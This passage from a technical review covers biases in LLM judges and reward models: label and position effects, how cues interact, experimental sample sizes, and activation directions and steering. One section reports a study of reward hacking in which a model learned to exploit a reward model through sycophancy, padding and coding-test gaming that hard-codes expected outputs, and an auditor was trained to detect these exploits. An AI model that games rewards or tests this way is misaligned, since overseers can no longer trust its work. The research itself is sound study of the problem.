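| Another model picked the set | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The "own" label added 0.42 to sets the judge had really picked and 0.43 to sets it had not picked, so the interaction was −0.01. When the same judges graded research proposals from 1 to 10, the label added 0.20 to the overall mark and the interaction was +0.02.

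This null result is fairly precise. For originality, the label added 0.53, and the 95% interval for the interaction ran from −0.14 to +0.05, so a large interaction is unlikely. But we can learn little about self-preference from this result, because the researchers paired sets that the judge scored almost equally without labels, which balanced out any self-preference before the labels were added.

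In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) found that a label's effect can depend heavily on the text. Three judges graded four of Popov's own documents under six filenames, such as "Document_from_Claude.md", with 152 grades for every combination. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored a document 0.10 lower when the filename contained Claude's name than when it contained a rival model's. But the difference was −0.56 for a book extract, −0.49 for an article on chess, −0.09 for a teaching assignment and +0.75 for an exam answer.

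*AMEL* (2026) reports a similar dependence for a different cue, a run of earlier messages that all lean towards "yes". The run raised the measure of bias by 0.200 on ambiguous items, but the interaction term for clearly negative items was −0.196, so the run had almost no effect on them.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) crossed authority with majority opinion, but in models answering questions rather than grading answers. Each model saw answers from six peers, and in half of the trials one peer had a title such as "team leader". When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the title raised the rate at which models endorsed it from 25.5% to 39.7%. Otherwise the title made almost no difference. Part of this interaction follows from the design, because when all the peers are right there is no wrong answer for the title to support.

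### Presentation order and grading instructions

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, crossed a real cue, the order of the answers, with the wording of the grading instructions. They used 102 pairs of answers of similar length, each with a known better answer. Qwen2.5-32B picked the better answer this often:

| Instructions | One order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
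| Neutral | 87.3% | 77.5% |
| Strict | 46.1% | 71.6% |

The strict instructions lowered the success rate by 41 percentage points in one order and 6 in the other, an interaction of 35 points. No change of scale can remove this interaction, because the order that works better under neutral instructions works worse under strict ones. Much of the interaction probably comes from ties, which count as failures here. Under the strict instructions, ties rose from 1 to 67 in 204 verdicts, while wrong choices fell from 35 to 16.

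The interaction did not appear in other judges. It was a non-significant −6 points for Qwen3.6-35B, and the published counts for Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b on the same pairs give −2 and −5. Usami and colleagues also warn that their test can't distinguish a real interaction from carryover between calls or from changes in the servers running the model.

Larger crossed studies vary the judge's design and leave out cues. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) combined three levels of prompt detail, two levels of reasoning effort and ten models into 60 judges. Each judge marked the same 600 answers as right or wrong. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but the share of a judge's errors that were too lenient fell by 28.9 percentage points with detailed prompts and differed by up to 56.1 points between models.

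They also built 120 judges for rating tasks by crossing prompt detail, model and rating scale. On a scale from −3 to +3, these judges overrated the toxicity of sentences by 0.31 points on average. Longer prompts reduced the error, which is an interaction between two design choices.

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found that the choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, the prompting strategy 1.2% and their interaction 5.6%. If cues behave like prompting strategies, results from a single judge, such as Hwang and colleagues' pair results, will be a poor guide to other judges.

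### "Compositional" bias in MM-JudgeBias

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) studies "compositional bias", a judge's failure to combine the question, the image and the answer when it grades. For example, a judge may give a high mark to a description of an image it cannot see. The term does not refer to how different biases combine.

Their results still contain a 2×2 design. They replaced the image with a black one, deleted the question, or did both, and measured how far the score fell on a scale from 0 (no fall) to 1 (a fall to the lowest mark).

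| Judge | No image | No question | Neither | Sum of the separate falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 1.19 |

The average over judges is close to additive, but GPT-5.1 and Qwen deviate from additivity in opposite directions. An average can therefore look additive when the individual judges are not. The joint fall is smaller than the sum of the separate falls in 21 of the 30 set-ups, though in five of these, including Gemini, it had to be smaller because the sum is above 1.

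A good judge should lower its score when the image is missing, so missing evidence isn't a cue in the usual sense. Lee and colleagues did test position bias, verbosity bias and self-preference, but each one separately.

### Style and correctness in RM-Bench

The best-known crossed design for reward models is *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024). It has 1,327 prompts, each with a correct and a wrong answer, and each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Easy" accuracy covers the three where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" the three where the styles match, and "hard" the three where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

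The first row below was the best overall result in 2024. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) list the later ones.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | 91.7 | 87.3 | 76.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

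The gap between easy and hard has shrunk from 42 points to 4 in the best of these models. Graders that apply written criteria can also do well. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 91.5 for one built on Qwen3.5-27B.

These three accuracies measure style bias but can't show whether style interacts with correctness. To see why, consider just two styles, and let q be the correct answer's lead in reward when both answers are concise. An elaborate style adds c to a correct answer's reward and w to a wrong one's. The average leads are then

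easy: q + c
normal: q + (c − w)/2
hard: q − w.

Each step, from easy to normal and from normal to hard, equals (c + w)/2 whether or not c and w are the same. The interaction, c − w, would appear only if the normal comparisons were split into the concise pair and the elaborate pair. The 2024 model's steps look quite different in accuracy (14 and 28 points) but are similar in log-odds (1.0 and 1.2).

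A debiasing run in *Patterning in Practice* follows the same arithmetic. The reward model's easy accuracy fell from 87.6 to 82.0, its normal accuracy rose from 70.6 to 71.2, and its hard accuracy rose from 42.4 to 52.6. A smaller style effect should lower easy accuracy, raise hard accuracy and leave normal accuracy roughly unchanged.

RM-Bench can't test an interaction between length and formatting either, because it has no concise answers with Markdown. The styles also differ in content. In the chat category, concise correct answers average 40 tokens and detailed ones 351, so the extra length is unlikely to be all padding.

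### Sixteen cells

A decisive experiment would cross all four cues: padding, citations, position, and whether the answer comes from the grader's own model family. For each question, models from two families, A and B, write a plain answer from the same list of facts. Researchers then make a padded version, a cited version and a version with both of each answer, which gives eight texts. A grader compares each text with a plain answer from a third family, once in each order. This gives 2⁴ = 16 cells per grader, enough to estimate the four main effects, the six pairwise interactions, and the interactions among three or four cues.

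The answer's content has to stay fixed when the cues change, which is easier for some cues than for others. In their study of seven cues, Xu and colleagues added claims about prestige or popularity without changing the answer's text, but they needed a language model to rewrite answers for verbosity and to choose where citations went. An experiment can put the citation in the same place every time, but people need to check that padding neither adds nor removes content.

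Authorship is the hardest factor to hold fixed. Labeling a text "your own answer" leaves its wording unchanged, but this tests how the grader responds to the label, which may differ from a preference for the grader's own style.

Every cue must also be tested on answers in both positions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), a study of judges for software engineering, the cues were always on the answer in position A. Some of them pushed judges away from that answer, but we can't tell whether they would also have pushed judges away from an answer in position B.

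Self-preference is an interaction between grader and author, so measuring it requires at least two graders. *Who Judges Matters* crossed four model families as judges and as authors in 9,312 comparisons. A common measure of self-preference had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers. Comparing different judges on the same family's answers removed this confound and left a same-family advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

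The same trick works for interactions. Let P(g, f) be the effect of padding on grader g's score for an answer by family f. The interaction between padding and self-preference is

½{[P(A, A) − P(A, B)] + [P(B, B) − P(B, A)]}.

If padding suits B's writing style, and both graders respond to that equally, the extra effect appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. With only grader A, this effect would look like an interaction between padding and self-preference.

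More graders would show how far the result generalizes, and each should grade every text. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) shows that this is feasible: every judge graded every essay repeatedly, in 110,571 calls. For the analysis, researchers could use the regression for comparisons in *Skewed Score* (2025), which has a separate length coefficient for each grader, and add products of cues to test for interactions.

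The experiment also needs a control that repeats one cue, because two cues might have a larger effect only by adding more persuasive text. This control requires two more versions of each answer, one with padding added twice and one with citations added twice. Guerra and colleagues included a similar control for their agents, repeating the same claim six times without attributing it to anyone.

### What half of the cells would confuse

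A standard way to save money is to run only half of the sixteen cells, such as those with an even number of cues (none, any two, or all four). This design estimates main effects well if interactions among three cues are small.

The design works badly for interactions between pairs of biases. In those eight cells, padding and citations are both present or both absent exactly when the same is true of the first slot and the grader's own authorship. The interaction between padding and citations is therefore calculated in the same way as the one between position and self-preference, and the experiment estimates only their sum. If one were +0.2 and the other −0.2, the estimate would be zero. The experiment also cannot separate padding with position from citations with self-preference, or padding with self-preference from citations with position.

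Changing one cue at a time requires even fewer conditions, but *BiAxisBias* (2026), a study of bias in language models generally, states that this design does not identify interactions. Its main test had 18 conditions of this kind, so the search for interactions used an older full grid with 33,600 responses.

### How many texts it takes

Interactions take many texts to measure. Suppose each cell of a 2×2 design has n different texts and scores within a cell have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error is then σ/√n for a main effect and 2σ/√n for the interaction. An interaction half as large as the main effect therefore requires 16 times as many texts for the same chance of detection, because doubling the standard error and halving the effect each multiply the required number by four.

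To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of size Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each cell needs

n = 4σ²(1.96 + 0.84)²/Δ².

With a standard deviation of 1.5 and an interaction of 0.1 points, n is about 7,000, or 28,000 texts over the four cells.

Most of that spread comes from differences in quality between texts, so it helps to grade the same text in all four versions. The text's quality then cancels out, leaving only the noise in each grade. In Popov's pilot with a small free model, the standard deviation of that noise was 0.536. Using 0.536 instead of 1.5 in the formula reduces the requirement to about 900 texts, each graded four times.

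That figure assumes the interaction is the same for every text, which is optimistic given Popov's main results. Claude Sonnet 5.5's response to its own family's label had a standard deviation of about 0.6 across the four documents. If the interaction varies by as much and each version gets m grades, the variance for each text is

0.6² + 4 × 0.536²/m.

Repeating the grades shrinks only the second part.

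| Design, for an interaction of 0.1 | Texts | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| Different texts in each cell | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Same texts, constant interaction | 900 | 3,600 |
| Same texts, varying interaction, one grade per version | 1,200 | 4,700 |
| Same texts, varying interaction, 12 grades per version | 360 | 17,200 |

Grading new texts is therefore more useful than grading the same texts again, unless new texts are hard to write. Even with unlimited repeats, a study would need about 280 texts. Popov's first study had 152 grades per combination but only four documents, so its results are very precise for those four but provide little evidence about documents in general. The second study used 90 texts and 12 grades for each.

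An experiment that crosses four cues has 16 cells, and every cell helps to estimate every interaction. If each cell has different texts, 28,000 grades are therefore enough to test any one of the six pairs of cues, the same number as in an experiment with two cues and four cells. If all 16 cells use the same texts, under the assumptions in the third row of the table, the experiment would need about 500 texts and 8,100 grades per grader. Correcting for six tests instead of one raises both numbers by about half.

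All of this assumes a numerical score, such as how strongly the judge prefers one answer. Plain verdicts contain less information. For the five 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested, the 95% intervals for the effect of a fake citation had widths of 12 to 17 changed verdicts per 100. An interaction of five verdicts per 100 would be too small to detect at that precision.

Testing reward models takes far fewer runs. Eight cells are enough without position as a cue, and repeats are unnecessary because these models normally give the same text the same score each time.

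Failing to find an interaction is evidence that biases add only if the interval around the estimated interaction is narrow. Usami and colleagues make the same point about their own experiment, saying that they would have needed an equivalence test with limits set in advance to claim that something stayed the same. For a test of whether biases interact, the limit could be a quarter of the smaller main effect.

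### What swapping the answers can reveal

Interactions that involve position are relatively easy to study because many researchers already show judges each pair in both orders. This is enough to measure how position interacts with any cue in the answers, even if nobody knows which answer is better.

Suppose padding is worth c + λ/2 in log-odds to the answer in the first slot and c − λ/2 to the answer in the second, so that λ is the interaction between padding and position. Let q be answer a's lead in quality over answer b, x the amount of padding in each answer, and κ the general advantage of the first slot. The log-odds that a wins are

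a first: q + c[x(a) − x(b)] + κ + ½λ[x(a) + x(b)]
a second: q + c[x(a) − x(b)] − κ − ½λ[x(a) + x(b)].

Subtracting the second line from the first and halving the result cancels quality and leaves κ + ½λ[x(a) + x(b)]. This equals κ when neither answer is padded and κ + λ when both are. The difference, λ, is the interaction.

The same derivation works if citations or self-preference replace padding, but not for an interaction between two cues that both belong to the answer. That interaction has the same sign in both lines, so subtracting one line from the other cancels it. Adding the lines keeps the interaction but also keeps q, and the two can't be separated from their sum.

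As with a single bias, the remedy is to compare versions of the same content, so that q is zero. Comparing the plain version with the padded one gives the effect of padding, and comparing it with the cited one gives the effect of the citation. Comparing it with the version that has both gives the two effects plus their interaction. Three pairings are therefore enough for two cues, which makes six comparisons per text when each pairing is run in both orders.

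Judging by existing data, the interaction between position and length is probably small. The length that matters for λ is the total for the two answers, and in the regression by Shi, Ma and colleagues, average length explained almost none of the preference for a slot. However, they measured that preference in counts of verdicts, so the analysis is worth repeating in log-odds.

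## Whether biases share directions inside the grader

Researchers can inspect an open model's internal state as it grades a text. If padding and citations change separate parts of that state, and no later step combines those parts, their effects on the score should add. If both cues change the same part, the second acts on a state that the first has already changed, so its effect could be larger or smaller than it would be alone.

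Separate directions would therefore suggest that biases add, and shared directions would suggest that they amplify each other or overlap. Neither finding would be conclusive, because the effects of cues that share a direction can still add, and cues with separate directions can still interact.

### Activations and superposition

An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer of a model produces for a token (a word or piece of a word). In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, each of the 32 layers produces 4,096 numbers per token, which define a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Interpretability researchers often assume that a feature of the text, such as the presence of a citation, moves this point in a particular direction. They compare directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

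A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, but language models seem to represent many more features than that. They can do so because a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of almost perpendicular directions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues described this way of storing features and called it superposition.

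The term "superposition" can be confusing here because physicists use "superposition principle" for something close to the opposite. Under that principle, the response to two causes together is the sum of the responses to each, as when two small waves cross. In a neural network, superposition means that features overlap, which is one reason to suspect that their effects might not add.

Superposition causes interference, which *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes as features using the same directions, so that changing one disturbs others. The paper distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features share a subspace (a small set of dimensions) because they are related. In its example, the features of a hand game share one subspace, and the features of a coin share another that is perpendicular to it. If graders are organized like this, an expert's approval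 and most people's approval might share a subspace while length has its own.

Length and citations tend to occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that when features are correlated, a network can give those that often occur together directions that reinforce each other, so that the interference between them helps. This arrangement is more common in models trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and it produces clusters of related features like those in real language models. Early work on superposition mostly assumed that features occur independently, which makes interference only noise for the network to filter out.

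Correlations also make the arrangement of features more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten models on each kind of data and compared the angles between features across models. With 90 features in 30 dimensions, the patterns of angles had an average correlation between models of 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated, 0.25 when they were correlated in pairs and 0.80 when they were correlated globally.

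Neither result is about graders. If both also apply to graders, those trained on similar text should store length and citations in similar arrangements. The two biases might then share directions in many graders for the same reason.

### How a threshold turns overlap into an interaction

Interference alone does not create an interaction. Reward models show this most clearly, because the last step of a typical reward model is a weighted sum,

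R = w·h + b,

where h is the final activation, w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose padding moves h by d₁, a citation moves it by d₂, and both together move it by d₁ + d₂. The reward then changes by w·d₁ + w·d₂, so the interaction is zero even if d₁ and d₂ point in exactly the same direction.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use this property to break a reward into a sum of contributions from separate features. They found 22 features behind the rewards for needlessly long answers, in families such as verbose elaboration, redundant restatement and unnecessary caveats. They found 19 behind the rewards for needless refusals, including refusal templates and hedging. The two lists look mostly distinct, although caveats and hedging are closely related. However, even when the contributions of features add up, the effects of cues may not, because one cue can change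 how strongly another activates a feature.

That can happen in the earlier layers, which contain units with thresholds. For example, a unit whose output is max(0, input − 0.3) responds only to the part of its input above 0.3. If padding and a citation each contribute 0.2, neither produces any output alone, but together they contribute 0.4 and the output is 0.1. The table compares this case with three others.

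| Case | Neither cue | Either cue | Both cues | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared unit, input starts at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| A separate unit for each cue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared unit, input starts at 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Shared unit, input starts at 0.5, each cue subtracts 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |

In the first row, the cues amplify each other. In the third, the plain answer has already brought the unit to its threshold, so the same two cues simply add. In the last row, the cues act as penalties, and they overlap because the first one has already switched the unit off. Cues that share a unit can therefore interact, but the starting point determines whether they do and whether they amplify each other or overlap. If a later layer subtracts the unit's output from the score, the sign of I flips.

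The two cues do not have to point in similar directions for this to happen. Suppose padding moves the activation by (0.28, 0) and a citation moves it by (0, 0.28), so that the two movements are perpendicular. A unit that reads along the diagonal between them still receives 0.2 from each. More generally, if the score depends on the activation through a smooth curve g along one direction u, then for small movements

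I ≈ g″ × (u·d₁) × (u·d₂),

where g″ is the curvature of g. An interaction needs a curve and two cues that both have a component along u. The cosine between the two cues doesn't appear in the formula, so it is a poor guide by itself.

The arrangement that Prieto and colleagues describe could amplify in this way. They find that networks combine reinforcing directions with thresholds, which prevent a feature from registering when only its neighbour is present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "thoroughness" unit has a threshold of 0.6 and receives an input of 1 from a citation and 0.5 from padding. Its output is then 0 for padding alone, 0.4 for a citation alone and 0.9 for both, so I is +0.5. If graders work like this, the cues most likely to amplify each other are those that usually occur together in natural text.

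### Seven cues inside an LLM judge

*Inside the Unfair Judge* provides the most detailed measurements of bias directions in LLM judges. Xu and colleagues drew questions from nine benchmarks and had seven judges score one answer at a time from 1 to 10. Every cue had a favourable and an unfavourable version. The consensus cue, for example, was a note that a large or small share of earlier reviewers had liked the answer. The researchers recorded the activations of three of the judges: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B.

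The table shows how far each cue moved Llama's average score, which was 5.84 for the plain answers.

| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of careful revision, or of none | +0.77 | −0.57 |
| Scholarly or emotional tone | +0.17 | −0.07 |
| Longer or shorter wording | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Citation, or "citation needed" markers | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| "GPT-4" or "GPT-2" as the source | +0.01 | −0.38 |
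| Author from a well or badly regarded group | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Approval or disapproval by most reviewers | −0.46 | −1.56 |

Unfavourable cues had much larger effects than favourable ones, and two of the favourable cues lowered the score. One of these, a note that more than 90% of reviewers approved of the answer, lowered it by almost half a point. Perhaps any such note lowers the score because it is out of place, and a negative one lowers it further. People who compared the plain and altered answers rated them as about equally good, so the lower scores are hard to justify by quality.

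To find a direction for each bias, Xu and colleagues recorded the judge's activation at the last token of the prompt, just before it gives its score. They subtracted the activation for the plain answer from the activation for the altered one, and kept only pairs in which the score had moved the expected way by at least two points. They then estimated the direction with six methods. Three summarize the differences, for instance by averaging them, and three find the boundary that best separates plain answers from altered answers whose scores moved strongly.

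Within each group of three, the estimates agreed closely, with cosines of at least 0.91. Between the groups, the cosines were only 0.55 to 0.65, which is far above chance but still means angles of about 49 to 57 degrees. Two reasonable definitions of the same bias direction can therefore differ a lot, so it is hard to say how small the angle between two different biases must be for them to count as sharing a direction.

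A single direction also leaves out much of each bias. For the five cues with published figures, the main direction accounted for 39% to 47% of the variation in how answers moved. Three directions accounted for 71% to 79% and five for 84% to 89%. Xu and colleagues conclude that each bias occupies a subspace of three to five dimensions, so two biases could share one of these dimensions and differ in the rest.

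The directions partly carry over between models. When the activations of the three judges are rotated into a common space, the directions for the same bias in different judges have cosines of 0.47 to 0.62, compared with about zero by chance. This fits the idea that correlations in training text push models towards similar arrangements, although the judges could also resemble each other for other reasons.

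### Steering scores up and down

A direction might accompany a bias without causing it. To test this, Xu and colleagues used each bias direction as a steering vector, which is a direction added to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. They added it to Llama's activations for plain answers, which contained no cue, and measured how far the distribution of scores moved. If all the scores move the same way, this distance equals the change in the average score.

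Adding the consensus direction moved scores by 3.43 points. The direction for shorter wording moved them by 1.46, and the one for a favourable revision claim by 0.85. Random directions of the same length moved them by only 0.14 to 0.31 points on average, so not every disturbance of this size has such a large effect.

Steering also worked in reverse. Subtracting a direction from the activations of answers with unfavourable cues removed 62% of the shift for authority, 61% for consensus and 52% for the revision claim. When the researchers estimated the directions on some answers and tested them on others, subtraction removed 54%, 51% and 45%.

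The directions can therefore control scores, but as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't establish that they normally produce the judge's biases. The steering was also stronger than the real cues. The consensus note itself moved scores by 1.66 points on the same measure, about half as far as steering along its direction did. Nonlinear effects that appear at twice the natural strength may be absent with an actual note.

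Another result hints that cues must pass a threshold to change the score. A classifier using Llama's activations detected whether an answer contained an unfavourable cue, with an AUC of 0.97. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Predicting whether the score would fall by at least one point was harder, with an AUC of 0.84. Xu and colleagues explain the gap by saying that many cues leave a clear trace in the activation but do not move it far enough to change the score.

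If so, a second cue that pushes the same way could carry the activation past the point where the score changes, as in the threshold example. But the judge gives whole-number scores, so the threshold might come from rounding rather than from anything inside the model. The probabilities the judge assigns to each possible score would help distinguish these two explanations.

### The swap test

To test whether the biases share directions, Xu and colleagues repeated the steering experiment with four unfavourable cues. For each cue, they kept the layer and strength fixed but replaced the bias's own direction with each of the other three in turn. The table gives the shift in Llama's scores, in points.

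| Bias | Its own direction | Another bias's direction (average) | Random direction (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's identity | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Authority | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Lack of revision | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the four biases partly share a subspace and that each also has a component of its own, because the results lie between two extremes. The first two columns would be equal if all four biases used one common direction, and the last two would be equal if the biases had nothing in common. In all four rows, the wrong bias's direction has 32% to 35% of the effect of the right one once the effect of a random direction is subtracted.

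Despite that consistency, the average over three substitutes may hide large differences between pairs. In its own test, the identity direction shifted scores by 2.65 at a strength of 58. The consensus test used a strength of 76, and stronger steering nearly always has a larger effect. If the identity direction shifted scores by at least 2.65 in the consensus test, the other two substitutes averaged at most about 0.75. Consensus and identity would then have much more in common than the table suggests, and the other pairs would have less. This is only a guess because the two tests used different sets of answers, and confirming it would require the shifts for each pair.

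The authority row is less reliable than the others. According to the caption, the test used the main direction of variation at layer 31, but the value of 1.62 matches a result from a different estimator at layer 30.

A more serious problem is that all four unfavourable cues may share something besides bias. In the published examples, each ends with a critical note in brackets: that few reviewers liked the answer, that its author is an extremist, that no source supports its claims, or that nobody has checked it. The researchers recorded activations just after the judge read this note. The shared third could therefore represent "a critical note follows this answer" rather than a link between social consensus and authority. The swap test did not include the cues for length and tone, which rewrite the answer without adding a note.

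Some of the overlap could also come from how the directions were estimated. Xu and colleagues estimated all four from answers whose scores had fallen by at least two points, so each direction may partly reflect falling scores in general. A useful control would be a direction estimated from answers that lose two points because of real errors. If that direction worked as well as the wrong bias's direction, the shared part would probably have little to do with bias.

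Finally, the test measures a shared influence on the score, not a shared direction. Two perpendicular directions can both lower a score. In plots of how individual answers moved, consensus and identity become easier to tell apart between layers 5 and 25, even though the directions for both lower the score. So the swap test is good evidence that the judge doesn't handle these four biases completely separately, but weak evidence that they interact, because a judge that simply adds two influences would give the same kind of result.

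### Two cues in one activation

*Inside the Unfair Judge* comes closest to combining cues in its search for stronger versions of single cues, including one with two "citation needed" markers in different sentences. For authority, the search raised the shift in scores from 0.78 to 1.05. The researchers varied several things at once and reported only the best result, so the search can't serve as the repeated-cue control that Hwang and colleagues' pair experiment lacked.

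The study also leaves out position bias and self-preference.

A direct test would apply the interaction formula to activations instead of scores. For each answer, a researcher would record the activation h at every layer for all four versions and calculate

J = h(both) − h(first only) − h(second only) + h(neither).

J is a vector that is zero at a given layer if the two cues move the activation independently up to that layer. If the scores show an interaction but J is close to zero at layer 20, the interaction must arise later, perhaps in a threshold near the output or in the rounding of the score. If J is already large at layer 10, the judge combines the cues early, while it is still processing the meaning of the text. Xu and colleagues had three of the four versions for every pair of cues, so they would need to add only the answers with both cues to measure J.

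### Sycophancy and length in a reward model

The best-known claim that two biases share a region of a reward model is about sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and length. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to earn high rewards by exploiting a reward model's weaknesses. They also trained an "auditor", a classifier that uses the reward model's last activation to estimate whether an answer is genuinely good or an exploit.

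Beigi and colleagues studied three exploits: sycophancy, excessive length and gaming of coding tests (for example, by writing the expected outputs into the program). In a two-dimensional plot of the reward model's activations, sycophantic and overlong answers occupied nearly the same region, while the coding exploits formed a separate cluster nearby. They suggest that sycophancy and length both exploit surface signs of helpfulness.

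The plot alone is weak evidence. It uses t-SNE, which keeps similar points together but distorts larger distances. It also shows whole answers rather than the change an exploit makes to an answer. Code differs from prose in many ways, so coding answers might form their own cluster even without exploits. A fairer plot would subtract the activation of a matched honest answer from each point, as Xu and colleagues did.

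Tests of the auditor are more informative. The table shows the auditor's AUC when Beigi and colleagues trained it on one kind of exploit and tested it on each of the three kinds.

| Trained on | Sycophancy | Length | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Length | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Coding | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

An auditor trained on sycophancy detects length exploits almost as well as one trained on length, and transfer in the other direction is nearly as strong. The two kinds of exploit must therefore leave similar traces in the activations. But the similarity may come from something else the two sets of answers share, such as the style of the model that wrote them.

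The exploiting model's behaviour doesn't fit a simple picture of shared directions, though. If sycophancy and length relied on the same weakness, training on one should strongly increase the other. Training on sycophancy did raise the rate of length exploits from 8.1% to 35.2%, but training on coding exploits raised it almost as much, to 31.4%. Training on length raised sycophancy only from 36.2% to 41.8%, while training on coding, the exploit that looked most distant in the activations, raised it to 58.7%. A general habit of chasing reward may be spreading between tasks, which would be a property of the trained model and not of the grader.

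Beigi and colleagues also trained a model on all three exploits together and concluded that experience with different exploits "compounds rather than competes". Their figures support this only for length, where the rate was 78.1% after joint training and 52.3% after training on length alone. The rates for sycophancy (68.9%) and coding (59.7%) were slightly lower than after training on those exploits alone (72.4% and 61.3%).

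Even the result for length doesn't show that cues interact in the grader, because it compares how often models produce an exploit after different training. A model could learn to write longer answers without the reward model giving extra credit for length and agreement together. Testing for that would require a 2×2 experiment on the reward model, with padding and agreement with the user's mistake as the two cues. The overlap in activations makes this pair a good candidate, but it doesn't predict whether their effects would amplify each other, overlap or simply add.

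## What adding steering vectors shows

A researcher can add two steering vectors to a model's activations at once and choose the strength of each. Nearly all published experiments steer text-writing models towards qualities such as conciseness or humour, so they apply to graders only by analogy. The two vectors also usually target separate qualities of the text, whereas two biases in a grader affect the same score.

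### Making and adding vectors

To make a steering vector, researchers run a model on pairs of contrasting prompts, for example one asking for a brief answer and one asking for a long one. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations at some layer for the two prompts in a pair, the vector is the average difference over N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻).

To steer towards two qualities, they add a weighted sum to the activation at that layer:

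h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂,

where α₁ and α₂ set the strengths. This method is known as contrastive activation addition.

The sum of two steering vectors may push the model more or less along each direction than intended. If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is c, the push along the first is (v₁ + v₂)·v₁ = 1 + c, as is the push along the second. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosines between vectors for five tones of writing at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. The table shows two of these pairs, with a perpendicular pair for comparison.

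| Pair | Cosine | Push along each direction | Length of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and expert | −0.45 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Perpendicular | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Casual and empathetic | 0.46 | 1.46 | 1.71 |

If the vectors differ in length, the longer one dominates the sum. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the longest of their vectors for character traits was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7, and 1.4 times as long at layer 14. Suppose two vectors have lengths 1 and 2.8 and the cosine between them is −0.45. Their sum has a component of 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26 along the shorter one, so adding both moves the model away from the trait the shorter one represents.

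The effects of the two vectors add up here, although Ghasemi and colleagues call this interference. The expert vector alone moves the activation by −0.45 along the concise direction. The positions along that direction are 0 with neither vector, 1 with the concise vector, −0.45 with the expert vector and 0.55 with both, so the interaction is I = 0.55 − 1 + 0.45 + 0 = 0. A steering study can reveal an interaction only if it measures each vector's separate effect on both qualities.

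### Does plain addition work?

Ghasemi and colleagues steered three small models towards every combination of one, two or three tones from a set of five, and did the same for five traits, including deception and empathy. They compared simply adding the vectors with their own method, ORBIT, which builds one shared subspace from all the vectors and rotates the activation within it. GPT-4o mini rated how strongly each output showed the targeted qualities. The table shows the average share of targeted qualities that improved in Llama-3.2-3B.

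| Qualities and method | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tones, plain addition | 95% | 49% | 35% |
| Tones, ORBIT | 97% | 55% | 48% |
| Traits, plain addition | 93% | 42% | 29% |
| Traits, ORBIT | 100% | 81% | 70% |

They also report a measure of gain that is positive only if every targeted quality improves. With plain addition of the tone vectors, this gain fell from +2.52 for one tone to +0.44 for two and −0.13 for three.

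Ghasemi and colleagues conclude that plain addition is unstable because the vectors overlap and differ in length. Those two problems can't fully explain the losses on the tones, since ORBIT was designed to handle both and lost nearly as much. ORBIT did far better on the traits, but it also acts at every layer, while plain addition acts at only one.

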